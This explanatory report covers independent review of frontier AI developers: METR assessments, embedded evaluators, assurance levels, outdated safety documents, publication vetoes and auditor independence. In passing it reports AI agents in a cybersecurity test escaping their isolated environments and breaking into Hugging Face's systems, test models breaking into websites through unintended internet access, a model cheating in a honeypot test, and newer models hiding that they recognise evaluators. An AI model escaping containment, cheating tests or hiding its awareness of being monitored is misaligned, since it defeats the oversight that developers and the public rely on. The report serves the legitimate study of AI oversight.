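| Opportunity: reading a model's reasoning would probably reveal misbehaviour on hard tasks, though monitoring systems varied in quality | Four benchmarks without written reasoning; experiments on misleading reasoning; the inspection at Anthropic | The models' design; how the companies trained and monitored them |

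The conclusion about means had the most support from direct tests. The conclusion about motive depended partly on a lack of known incidents, and METR could learn only of incidents that it saw itself or that someone else noticed and shared.

The conclusion about opportunity relied most on what the companies told METR. METR argued that the models couldn't do long chains of reasoning without writing them down, so a monitor could read them. This argument depended on information about how the companies had designed the models, and on statements that they hadn't deliberately trained the reasoning to look legible. METR could partly check the argument by testing how well the models did without written reasoning, but it had inspected monitoring from inside only one of the four companies.

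METR acknowledges that the terms affected the evidence. A company could leave the project without public notice until it had approved the disclosure of its information, so readers can't tell whether another company joined and then withdrew. Companies could also remove or anonymise their own information. METR noted these changes only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and says that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly to protect its relationships with the companies.

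Even so, METR had a better basis for a conclusion here than in its reviews of written risk reports, because it set the questions and could compare the answers with its own tests. In those reviews, it mostly examined arguments that the developer had chosen to make.

### Working inside the developer

An embedded assessment goes further by having evaluators work inside the company, usually at its offices. In a September 2026 paper, Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior researchers on model alignment (the work of making models pursue acceptable aims). Evaluators would then have access to staff, internal documents, and infrastructure such as monitoring systems and unreleased models.

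An evaluator can use each source to check the others. Suppose a policy requires someone to review every serious alarm within an hour, but an engineer mentions that nobody is on duty at weekends, and the system's log shows that alarms raised on Saturdays waited a median of 19 hours. The policy alone would have misled the evaluator, who would have found the engineer's remark hard to prove without the log. The log also lets the evaluator tell the company how far its practice falls short of its policy.

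Charnock and colleagues expect five benefits. Evaluators can examine sensitive material without the company sending it over the internet. They can assess risks that depend on how the company works in practice, and follow up surprises quickly. They may find weaknesses before an incident, and if one happens, they can investigate sooner because the contracts and access are already in place. Assessing risks that depend on the company's practice seems the most important benefit, since a remote evaluator often can't tell whether a copy of an internal system matches the real one.

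Evaluators inside the company may also overhear secrets unrelated to their work. While assessments remain voluntary, they could penalise the more open companies, because a company that refuses to take part avoids the risk of embarrassing findings and court-ordered disclosure. Assessments also take up staff time on both sides, and few organisations are qualified to do them.

The paper sets out seven questions for the developer and evaluators to settle beforehand.

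| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What will evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; limits on what agents can do and reach; model alignment | At least these three |
| How will they gather information? | Infrastructure; staff; documents | All three |
| How long will they stay? | A fixed period; until they finish agreed work; continuously | Continuously |
| When will assessments happen? | When the developer chooses; on a schedule; after certain events; unannounced | All the time, with special investigations after serious incidents or changes |
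| What terms will apply? | Access rights; security; independence; legal protection | Agree on all four in advance |
| What will the public learn? | Nothing; that a review took place; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Who will hear about serious concerns? | Nobody in particular; a senior safety employee; the board or a similar body; the government | The senior employee, then the board, with a route to government as a later step |

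Continuous assessment has precedents. For example, the US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at every plant. But people who work together for years may become reluctant to criticise one another. The lawyer Lilian Edwards told Krywko that giving evaluators desks alongside employees was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Charnock et al. suggest that colleagues who work elsewhere should periodically review the embedded evaluators' findings. Such reviews would help correct biased conclusions, but they would not make up for questions the evaluators never asked.

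### The two pilots

In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks inside Anthropic, examining part of the company's monitoring of its internal agents. The pilot inspection revealed previously unknown weaknesses. One person can't cover much of a large company in three weeks, so the pilot is stronger evidence that inspections are worthwhile than it is of how good Anthropic's safeguards are overall.

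The second pilot followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got out of their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts many open models. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI. They describe their work in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

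OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. They were not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, its planned fixes or how the behaviour had arisen in training. The investigators also couldn't run the main model involved. OpenAI had deactivated it and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could ask for data from OpenAI's infrastructure but couldn't retrieve it themselves.

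The investigators had to find out whether OpenAI had given them enough records. On their first two visits they worked with about 285 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied another 1,196, some of which overlapped with the first. They then took a random sample of 100 messages that agents had sent one another and looked for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their records were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant message activity, although many records had small gaps. Any reviewer who receives a selection of files could use a similar check if they have a second source to compare it with.

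The investigators couldn't read all the records themselves. METR says most of them are many millions of tokens long. Even at two million tokens each, 1,300 records would come to about two billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 65 years to read that much.

The investigators relied on AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The agents missed a large amount of data in an early chart and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of records. They tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, which may have made its behaviour sound more innocent than it was. The investigators checked what they could, but short extracts were hard to understand without much context. They think a person with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes.

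The choice of model made this worse, because the analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception but weren't confident that they would have caught it. A model from another developer would have been a useful check on at least part of the work.

Before the investigation began, METR had called for outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. At OpenAI, the investigators could do neither for the main model. They could reconstruct much of what its agents had done, but couldn't change the conditions and see whether the agents would do it again.

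### How much assurance a review gives

The claim "An independent expert reviewed our safeguards" could describe a two-week test or a permanent team of inspectors. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make the difference clear. The dates are the paper's estimates, made in January 2026, and it describes the costs as very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | Main access | What it could detect | What it could miss | When it might be possible |
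|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model; some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps between policy and documents | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | Already |
| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals; extensive documents; interviews across the company | Careless practice; selective reporting of good results | Sophisticated fraud; problems in areas nobody sampled | Early to mid-2026 |
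| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models' internals; any system, process or decision | Most concealment; large training runs the company didn't disclose | Highly sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | As above, plus checks on the hardware and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating | Possibly late 2027 |

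The paper recommends the first level for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. The Frontier Risk Report seems to fall between the two. METR looked at whole companies and saw a good deal of private information, but it accepted much of it on trust. The two pilots are harder to assign to a level because they examined a small area in depth. A single level could therefore mislead readers unless the auditor also states which parts of the company it applies to.

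The difference between the second and third levels matters most to a sceptical reader. At the second, auditors still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. They can discover that a team ignored its own release checklist, but might never hear about a model that the company kept off the list of systems to audit. To find it, they would need an independent record of how the company used its computing power, which the paper acknowledges is technically hard to produce.

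### Whether reviewers can keep pace

The second assurance level was supposed to be possible by the middle of 2026, but in September Krywko reported that there was still no standard for a rigorous audit. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to host embedded evaluators, so demand for qualified people could soon grow much faster than the supply. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. That may be too strict for an audit of one safeguard, but it shows that a team of one or three people is far from able to examine a whole company.

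Money is a further constraint. The OpenAI investigation used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. METR takes no payment for such assessments, so it depends less on fees than an auditor does, but it might not have been able to afford the analysis without OpenAI's help.

AI tools let a few people search far more material than they could read, and the tools will probably become more reliable. But the same progress gives developers more agents to oversee and may make tests harder to interpret. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised who they were talking to, but newer ones don't.

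More access won't help reviewers much if they can't find what they need. Chiodo argues that a million documents are no more use to an auditor than none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. The OpenAI investigation partly supports this, since the three investigators spoke to nine of the company's researchers in some depth. But one reason for their second visit was to clarify how OpenAI had compiled the data from the first. A page or two explaining which records OpenAI had searched, what it had searched for and what was missing might have saved some of that time.

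## Keeping the documents in step with a changing system

Unlike the deactivated model at OpenAI, most systems that outsiders review are still running, and their developers keep changing them. A report that was accurate in March may be wrong by June. Documentation drift is the growing mismatch between a changing system and the document that describes it.

### How an accurate document goes out of date

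A document can become wrong even if nobody changes the model's weights. Suppose a hospital's file on its AI assistant says that a filter stops 90% of requests for dangerous doses, and that the model refuses 98% of the rest. About 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.2% of these requests then succeed. Someone later switches off the filter because it was also blocking pharmacists. The model still refuses 98% of the requests it receives, but it now receives all of them, so 2% succeed, ten times as many as before.

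AI systems drift for several reasons:

- The developer replaces the model. In peralice's honeypot test, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less often than Fable 5.1, so even a small change in version number can make an old result useless.
- The developer or a customer changes the instructions or filters, as the hospital did.
- The system gets new tools. A test of the advice a model gives doesn't cover what it might do once it can edit patient records.
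- People find new uses for it. The system itself hasn't changed, but the tests in its documents no longer match what people do with it.

The developer can also change the standard it measures the system against. Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi, 2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August 2026 report reworded its risk thresholds. The threshold for new biological weapons now depends only on whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts. Anyone comparing a rating with an earlier one therefore has to check whether the threshold, and not just the model, has changed.

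### An experiment with outdated diagrams

Experiments on software documents usually compare good documents with none, but *A Pilot Experiment to Quantify the Effect of Documentation Accuracy on Maintenance* (Leotta, Ricca and colleagues, 2013) compared two outdated sets. The researchers asked 21 final-year students in Genoa to make four changes to each of two Java programs, one for recording marks and one for managing apartment buildings. Each student had the source code for both programs, with older diagrams for one and newer diagrams for the other.

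The researchers needed a number for how well the diagrams matched the code. They counted the share of classes (the units that Java programs consist of) in a diagram that also existed in the code, and multiplied it by how similar the two versions of those classes were on average. For the marks program, the calculation went as follows:

- older diagrams: 11 of 30 classes matched, with a similarity of 0.8707, so the index was 11/30 × 0.8707 ≈ 0.319
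- newer diagrams: 28 of 43 classes matched, with a similarity of 0.6271, so the index was 28/43 × 0.6271 ≈ 0.408

The newer index is 28% higher, although the classes that matched were described less accurately than before. The index also ignores classes missing from the diagrams, and even the newer diagrams left out 61 of the program's 89 classes. A similar index for a system card would show how much of the card was still true, but not what it omitted.

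With the newer diagrams, students completed one correct task about every 22 minutes on average, compared with every 25 minutes with the older ones (0.046 versus 0.040 correct tasks a minute, a 15% increase; p = 0.04). Of the individual tasks, only the fourth showed a significant difference (p = 0.009). On the first two, students did slightly worse on average with the newer diagrams.

The pilot is too small to settle much. Its p-value of 0.04 comes from a one-tailed test, which assumes that better diagrams can only help, and a two-tailed test would give roughly 0.08. Leotta and colleagues also couldn't tell how much the students had used the diagrams, because some forgot to operate the time-tracking software properly. The result fits the earlier finding that diagrams help most with difficult changes. But because every student had diagrams, it doesn't show whether an outdated document is better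 than none.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The students could check a doubtful diagram against the code, while the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) depended much more on what Boeing told it when certifying the 737 MAX. The aircraft had a new software function, MCAS, that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail.

According to the US House Transportation Committee, Boeing first designed MCAS to act only at high speed in unusual conditions, and to move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. In March 2016 Boeing let MCAS act at those speeds too and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The FAA certified the aircraft a year later.

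The FAA later commissioned a review by a team from eleven organisations, including NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The team's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (JATR, 2019), found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans and some safety documents to describe the wider role of MCAS. Boeing also wrote many of the documents by revising those for the previous 737, which scattered the description of MCAS across several files. The FAA received a summary of the hazard analysis, but important assumptions behind it stayed in Boeing's internal records.

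One assumption was that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds if MCAS activated by mistake. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds it would move about 1.1 degrees, which Boeing thought a pilot could overcome. The pilot's reaction time matters far more with a limit of 2.5 degrees, which lets the movement continue for 9.3 seconds, than with a limit of 0.6 degrees, which stops it after 2.2 seconds however slowly the pilot reacts. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". The House Transportation Committee reports that Boeing never gave the FAA this information.

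About three hours after Boeing's managers approved the stronger MCAS, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew's manual. An FAA official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee could not determine whether the Boeing pilot knew about it.

In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor data caused MCAS to repeatedly push down the noses of two aircraft. Both crashed, killing 346 people.

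Boeing replied that it had told the FAA about the change many times, and that FAA staff had watched the stronger version in flight tests. This may be true, but a government inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change while key certification engineers did not, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS in original 737* reports that several of those engineers first got a full picture of MCAS in January 2019, after the first crash. Telling some of a regulator's staff about a change is a poor substitute for correcting the document that the others will read.

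Outdated documents were only part of the problem. In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might have a "greater certification and training impact". The FAA also had few people to read the documents. JATR counted 45 staff in the office that oversaw Boeing and about 1,500 in the Boeing unit that did certification work on the FAA's behalf. JATR still believed more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

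After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA drafted a review that found gaps in what Boeing had told it but no "noncompliances". An AI developer could likewise let its documents fall behind its system without breaking the rules, unless they specify which changes require an update.

### Whether AI can keep documents current

Documents often fall behind because updating them is nobody's priority. Bhat, Arawjo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 31 experienced technical writers for *A Second Set of Eyes*, who said that documentation typically lags behind development. One described being asked, when a product was about 90% finished, to write an 86-page guide in a week. The writers also depend on engineers to check their work, but can't make them do it.

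AI may make this worse by speeding up development but not documentation. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 151 participants, nearly all professional developers, in which those using AI assistants added a feature to a program in 30.7% less time at the median. A team that always worked this much faster could make about 1/(1 − 0.307) = 1.44 times as many changes in the same period, and each change might make a sentence in the documents wrong.

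The same experiment offers maintainers some reassurance. When new participants changed the resulting programs without AI, their speed and code quality did not differ significantly whether or not the original developer had used an assistant. But Borg and colleagues ran the experiment in late 2024, before coding agents were common, and they studied code rather than documents.

AI can also do some of the updating. Some of the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed already use coding agents to make the same correction on many pages, such as marking a feature as withdrawn. One wanted a tool that could find where a change had made "one sentence buried halfway down" another document wrong. This is a good job for a language model because somebody has already established the new fact, and the model only has to find the outdated statement.

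Models are worse at detecting missing information. Writers complained that models tend to call a document complete without having the information needed to judge. The tool Eghbali and colleagues built for code also marked some incomplete descriptions as complete. Much of the information a model would need to check a system card is in the developer's internal files, which companies are often unwilling to give to an outside provider's model.

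Anthropic tried something like this in its August risk report, which includes Claude's review of the report. Mowshowitz notes that Claude raised a concern about one of the arguments and cited two other sections in support. Such cross-checking is useful in a document too long for most people to remember in full. But comparing sections won't reveal a fact missing from all of them, such as the existence of platforms without biology filters, which the February report overlooked.

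Automation will probably keep documents more accurate on facts that software can look up, such as which tools a model can use. It is more likely to introduce plausible errors when someone has to judge whether an old test still applies. For example, an agent could update a system card every night to name the latest model, even if nobody had repeated the tests. Readers would then be worse off than with an obviously old card, because they would have no sign that the results came from an older model. Each result should therefore show the date of its test, even if the page has been edited since.

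### Reading time and release dates

The August risk report is 186 pages long, according to Mowshowitz, who found it hard to get through. At 500 words a page and 250 words a minute, reading it once would take about six hours. A determined volunteer can do that, but many people won't finish, and checking the argument takes much longer. Technical writers told Bhat and colleagues that reviewers of long documents often read the beginning carefully and then skim or stop. An important change on page 150 may therefore go unnoticed even if the developer described it accurately.

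A list of changes would have saved readers less time than usual, because almost everything in the August report was new. Anthropic deserves some credit for this, since it disclosed a lot that it didn't have to. The report covers an unreleased model, somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, that the company intends to use only internally. Someone who read every product's system card might not have known this model existed.

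Reviewers also have little time before the next release. Anthropic published its system card for Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, with Fable 5.1 in between. That is an average of 11 weeks between versions. METR finished its review of the February risk report on 27 April, at least eight weeks after the report came out.

Risk reports are also slightly out of date when they appear. The August report covered events up to 15 July. Mowshowitz thought that delay would have "seemed fine" a year earlier. If an outside review had begun in mid-August and taken eight weeks, it would have appeared in mid-October and described the company as it was three months before.

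A late review can still be useful if its reasoning holds for the new model. Reviewers can check this in the new model's system card and concentrate on the differences. But many small differences can add up. JATR found that the rules for approving modified aircraft dealt well with separate changes but not with their cumulative effects. If each of five versions scores 4% higher than the last on a test of dangerous abilities, no single increase looks important, but the fifth version scores about 22% higher than the original (1.04^5 ≈ 1.22). Developers should therefore compare each new model with the last one that outsiders reviewed fully, as well as with its immediate predecessor.

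### Remedies and their costs

Continuous embedded assessment would help reviewers keep up with system changes, but few developers have it. The measures below require fewer resources and would also help readers without on-site access.

| Remedy | What it catches | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version identifiers for the model, instructions, filters and tools | A test result that belongs to a different system | Little money, but customers can see how often the system changes | Whether the change matters |
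| A dated change log | Changes since the reader last looked | Staff time, and more to read | Changes that nobody reports |
| Stated conditions that void a conclusion | A safety argument whose assumptions no longer hold | New tests or a delayed release when a condition is met | Dangers that nobody foresaw |
| Automatic checks of documents against live settings | A filter that is off when the document says it is on | Building the checks and repairing them when the system changes | Whether the filter works |

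A version identifier should cover the whole system. "Fable 5.2" names a product, but a customer's results may also depend on instructions and filters that change from week to week. The developer could give each combination of model, instructions and filters a short code, print it beside every test result, and send it with every reply from the model. The hospital engineer could then see that last month's tests were run on a different system. This only works if the developer issues a new code for every change, which an outsider can't easily verify.

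Change logs are common, but readers can't tell from an entry such as "improved safety filters" which conclusions to doubt. The entry would be more useful if it listed the affected claims and whether anyone had repeated the tests. JATR recommended that manufacturers report any change in what a function does as early as possible, regardless of how dangerous it first appears. AI developers should adopt the same rule for filters, tools and monitoring, because the person making a change may not know which safety arguments depend on it. Developers should also keep earlier versions of the document, as auditors must.

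Conditions that void a conclusion are the least familiar of these remedies and probably the most useful. A risk report might say:

> This conclusion no longer applies if the biology filter is off for more than 24 hours on any platform, if the model gains unsupervised internet access, or if a later version scores above 60% on the virology test.

A reader could then judge, without rereading the whole report, whether the conclusion still held. But the developer would have to honour the conditions, and might find one inconvenient just before a release. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, a leading developer would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. Some thresholds will turn out to be badly chosen. When a developer changes one, it should publish the old wording, the new wording and the reason, so that outsiders can judge whether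 the change fixes a bad threshold or just avoids an inconvenient one.

Automatic checks would make such conditions easier to enforce. Software companies already use tools that carry out the steps in a manual and block publication if one fails. A similar program could compare a risk report's list of settings with the live system every night and alert someone if they differed. Anthropic could have used such a program in 2026. In one of its tests, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and broke into real websites in three incidents. The company noticed only when the events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. A nightly check might have caught this much sooner if someone had written down that the test should have no internet access.

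These checks need maintenance too. The technical writers told Bhat and colleagues that maintaining such tools often falls to one person and takes time away from writing. If that person leaves, the checks may stop working, or keep passing even though nobody has updated the list. The developer should therefore occasionally break a setting on purpose in a copy of the system and see whether anyone gets an alert.

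## Publishing the findings and getting problems corrected

An outside reviewer's findings do little good if nobody has to respond to them. In the invented example, an evaluator learned that a developer's serious alarms waited a median of 19 hours on Saturdays. The evaluator understands the fault, but it will remain until the developer puts someone on duty at weekends. If a contract forbids the evaluator to mention it outside the company, nobody else can press for the change.

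Oversight therefore also needs someone who is free to report faults and someone who can require corrections. For frontier AI, a reviewer's freedom to report faults mostly depends on a contract they sign before seeing anything.

### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

In most places a developer can refuse a review. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute. Anthropic's November system card listed the UK AI Security Institute as a tester, but that testing was also voluntary.

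Developers also pay some of their reviewers. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, though Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but it accepted free use of the company's models for its latest assessment. It raised about $71 million in commitments from other sources in the six months to August 2026.

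There is good evidence from pollution auditing that pooled funding helps. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the regulator, that assigned some factories an auditor at random, paid that auditor from a central fund and rechecked some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the legal limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the source of the money mattered. Rechecking is also easier for pollution readings than for AI evaluations, where two competent evaluators may disagree about what to measure.

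Evaluators can also be tied to the AI industry through their staff. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve evaluation organisations that includes METR, because many of its members share funders and staff with one another and with the AI industry. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) says the employment check in the forum's written independence standard misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator could therefore pass the check while negotiating a large salary with the company under review.

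The gap that Bak-Coleman, a hostile critic, points out would be easy to close. US law already bars an accounting firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked for the firm on that company's audit within the past year. Evaluators' contracts tend to address the opposite problem, that someone will take secrets to a competitor.

Bak-Coleman also complains that evaluators may soften their findings to be invited back. This problem is harder to fix because disclosure doesn't remove the incentive. Only a right to return would do that, and evaluators of frontier models have that right only in the few cases where a law provides it.

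### Vetoes and redactions

When METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about automated research in May 2026, Anthropic could veto publication. It didn't use the veto and made no redactions, even though METR had concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR still wants developers to be able to redact future reviews but not veto their publication.

An unused veto is still a problem because readers see only the published reviews and can't tell whether others were blocked. Suppose a reviewer carries out 10 reviews and finds serious faults in 4, and the developer blocks 3 of those 4. The public then sees 7 reviews, 1 of them unfavourable, and would put the rate of serious faults at about 14% instead of 40%. With redaction, readers at least know that a review took place and that something is missing from it.

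Anthropic gave up the veto in October, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get employee-like access. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article, quotes the terms. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

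METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out three weeks later, was redacted much more heavily than any of METR's earlier reviews. It estimates how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential details because they might help rival developers move faster. For this assessment, it had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, which is far broader than the categories it had announced. The work began in August, so older terms may have applied.

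Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a competitor would want evidence about what makes research faster. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement where they would most like to check it. METR did what it could by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Anthropic had no veto, so it also couldn't stop METR from disagreeing in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the risk had been low in July but said Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

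Other arrangements give the public less information. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes a developer that let outside testers choose their methods but had its own experts rate the severity of the results and write the reports. In 2026 the auditing organisation AVERI tested Google's Gemini with a system that hid AVERI's questions from Google and the model's weights from AVERI. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains that Google got a confidential report and the public got no safety score. Confidentiality was reasonable for a trial of the method, but if it became normal practice, customers would learn almost nothing from the words "independently audited".

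### The negotiations that Reuters reported

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" days later. On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies had meanwhile sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

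The companies feared that evaluators working inside one laboratory would carry its secrets to another. The two sides discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Another person told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with what is needed to judge a model's risk.

Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that until at least 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators published. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. The article also includes the companies' replies.

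Anthropic replied that the account didn't fit all its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, reached their own findings and decided what to publish. With new organisations, it said, it kept the right to review and approve reports while those organisations learned how its models work.

OpenAI replied that it did not want to approve whole reports. It said that it usually removes confidential details and that evaluators can tell readers when it has made large cuts.

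Anthropic's reply confirms part of the story, since the right to approve a report is also the right to block it. A company would understandably want to correct a new evaluator's misunderstandings, but it could do that by commenting on a draft or publishing a response. Readers also know least about the independence of new evaluators.

OpenAI's position matches the terms of the Hugging Face investigation by METR and Redwood Research. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) notes that OpenAI could remove non-public information, and that the investigators changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report after the company commented. They said they had left out nothing relevant to their conclusions apart from the exclusions they identified. Some of the edits probably improved the report, but a change of emphasis can alter what a reader remembers,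 and no redaction mark shows where it was made. Evaluators could easily solve this by keeping the draft they sent to the developer and letting a later reviewer compare it with the published version.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can also tell reviewers about a problem. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press covered both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

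OpenAI said it dismissed the three for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety.

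These accounts conflict about motive, but both could be partly true. Someone whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share a document that a policy protects, and a company can enforce that policy more strictly against people who have become inconvenient. An outsider can't tell what happened here without seeing the messages and the policy and knowing how OpenAI had treated similar cases.

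Whoever is right about the dismissals, employees who aren't sure what they may tell an evaluator will now probably say less. This matters to reviewers because the investigators at OpenAI in the summer learned a good deal from speaking to nine of its researchers. Before each assessment, the developer and the evaluator should therefore agree on a written list of what staff may not discuss, and staff should be free to discuss everything else.

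The law gives only partial protection. California's SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who work on serious safety risks and report a substantial danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators or journalists. An earlier letter from AI company employees, covered by Computer Weekly, proposed broader protection. Staff would first raise concerns through an anonymous process that reached the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation, but would remain free to go to the public where no such process existed.

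### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Developers are to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work. An independent committee of each company's board is to oversee the findings and the response to them, so reviewers would have a designated body to report to.

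According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

A company may settle an auditor's scope, access and fee a month before anyone knows what the auditor should check, so the contracts signed in December should at least let the auditor reopen those terms once the standards exist.

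Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with reviews of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, and would benefit if companies had to use accredited assessors. That is a reason to be cautious about the proposed remedy of accreditation, but the objection doesn't depend on Desai's motives. Accreditation could also shut out small research groups that understand the models better than an accounting firm does. One of Desai's examples is a firm that helps design a company's controls and then audits them, which a short rule could forbid without requiring accreditation.

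The accord also lacks a penalty. A company that misses the December deadline would be embarrassed and might annoy the White House, but a voluntary commitment gives nobody the right to a correction.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City has tried mandatory audits with weak terms. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for race and sex bias every year and to publish the results.

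For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for these results on the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports (4.6%) and 13 of the notices that employers must give job applicants (3.3%). The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because an employer largely decides for itself whether its tool is covered. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer with no report uses no such tool, has decided the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring the law.

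The audits that employers published report an impact ratio, which is one group's success rate divided by that of the most successful group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 42% of women, the ratio for women is 0.42/0.50 = 0.84. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination, and nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result could also decide that its tool wasn't covered and publish nothing, which would keep the result from readers just as a veto would.

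Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and found problems at every stage. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and from the companies that made the tools. People disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The law relied on publicity, so an employer could publish evidence of bias and keep using the tool unless another law prohibited it.

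Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city agency had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The fine for a first violation is at most $500.

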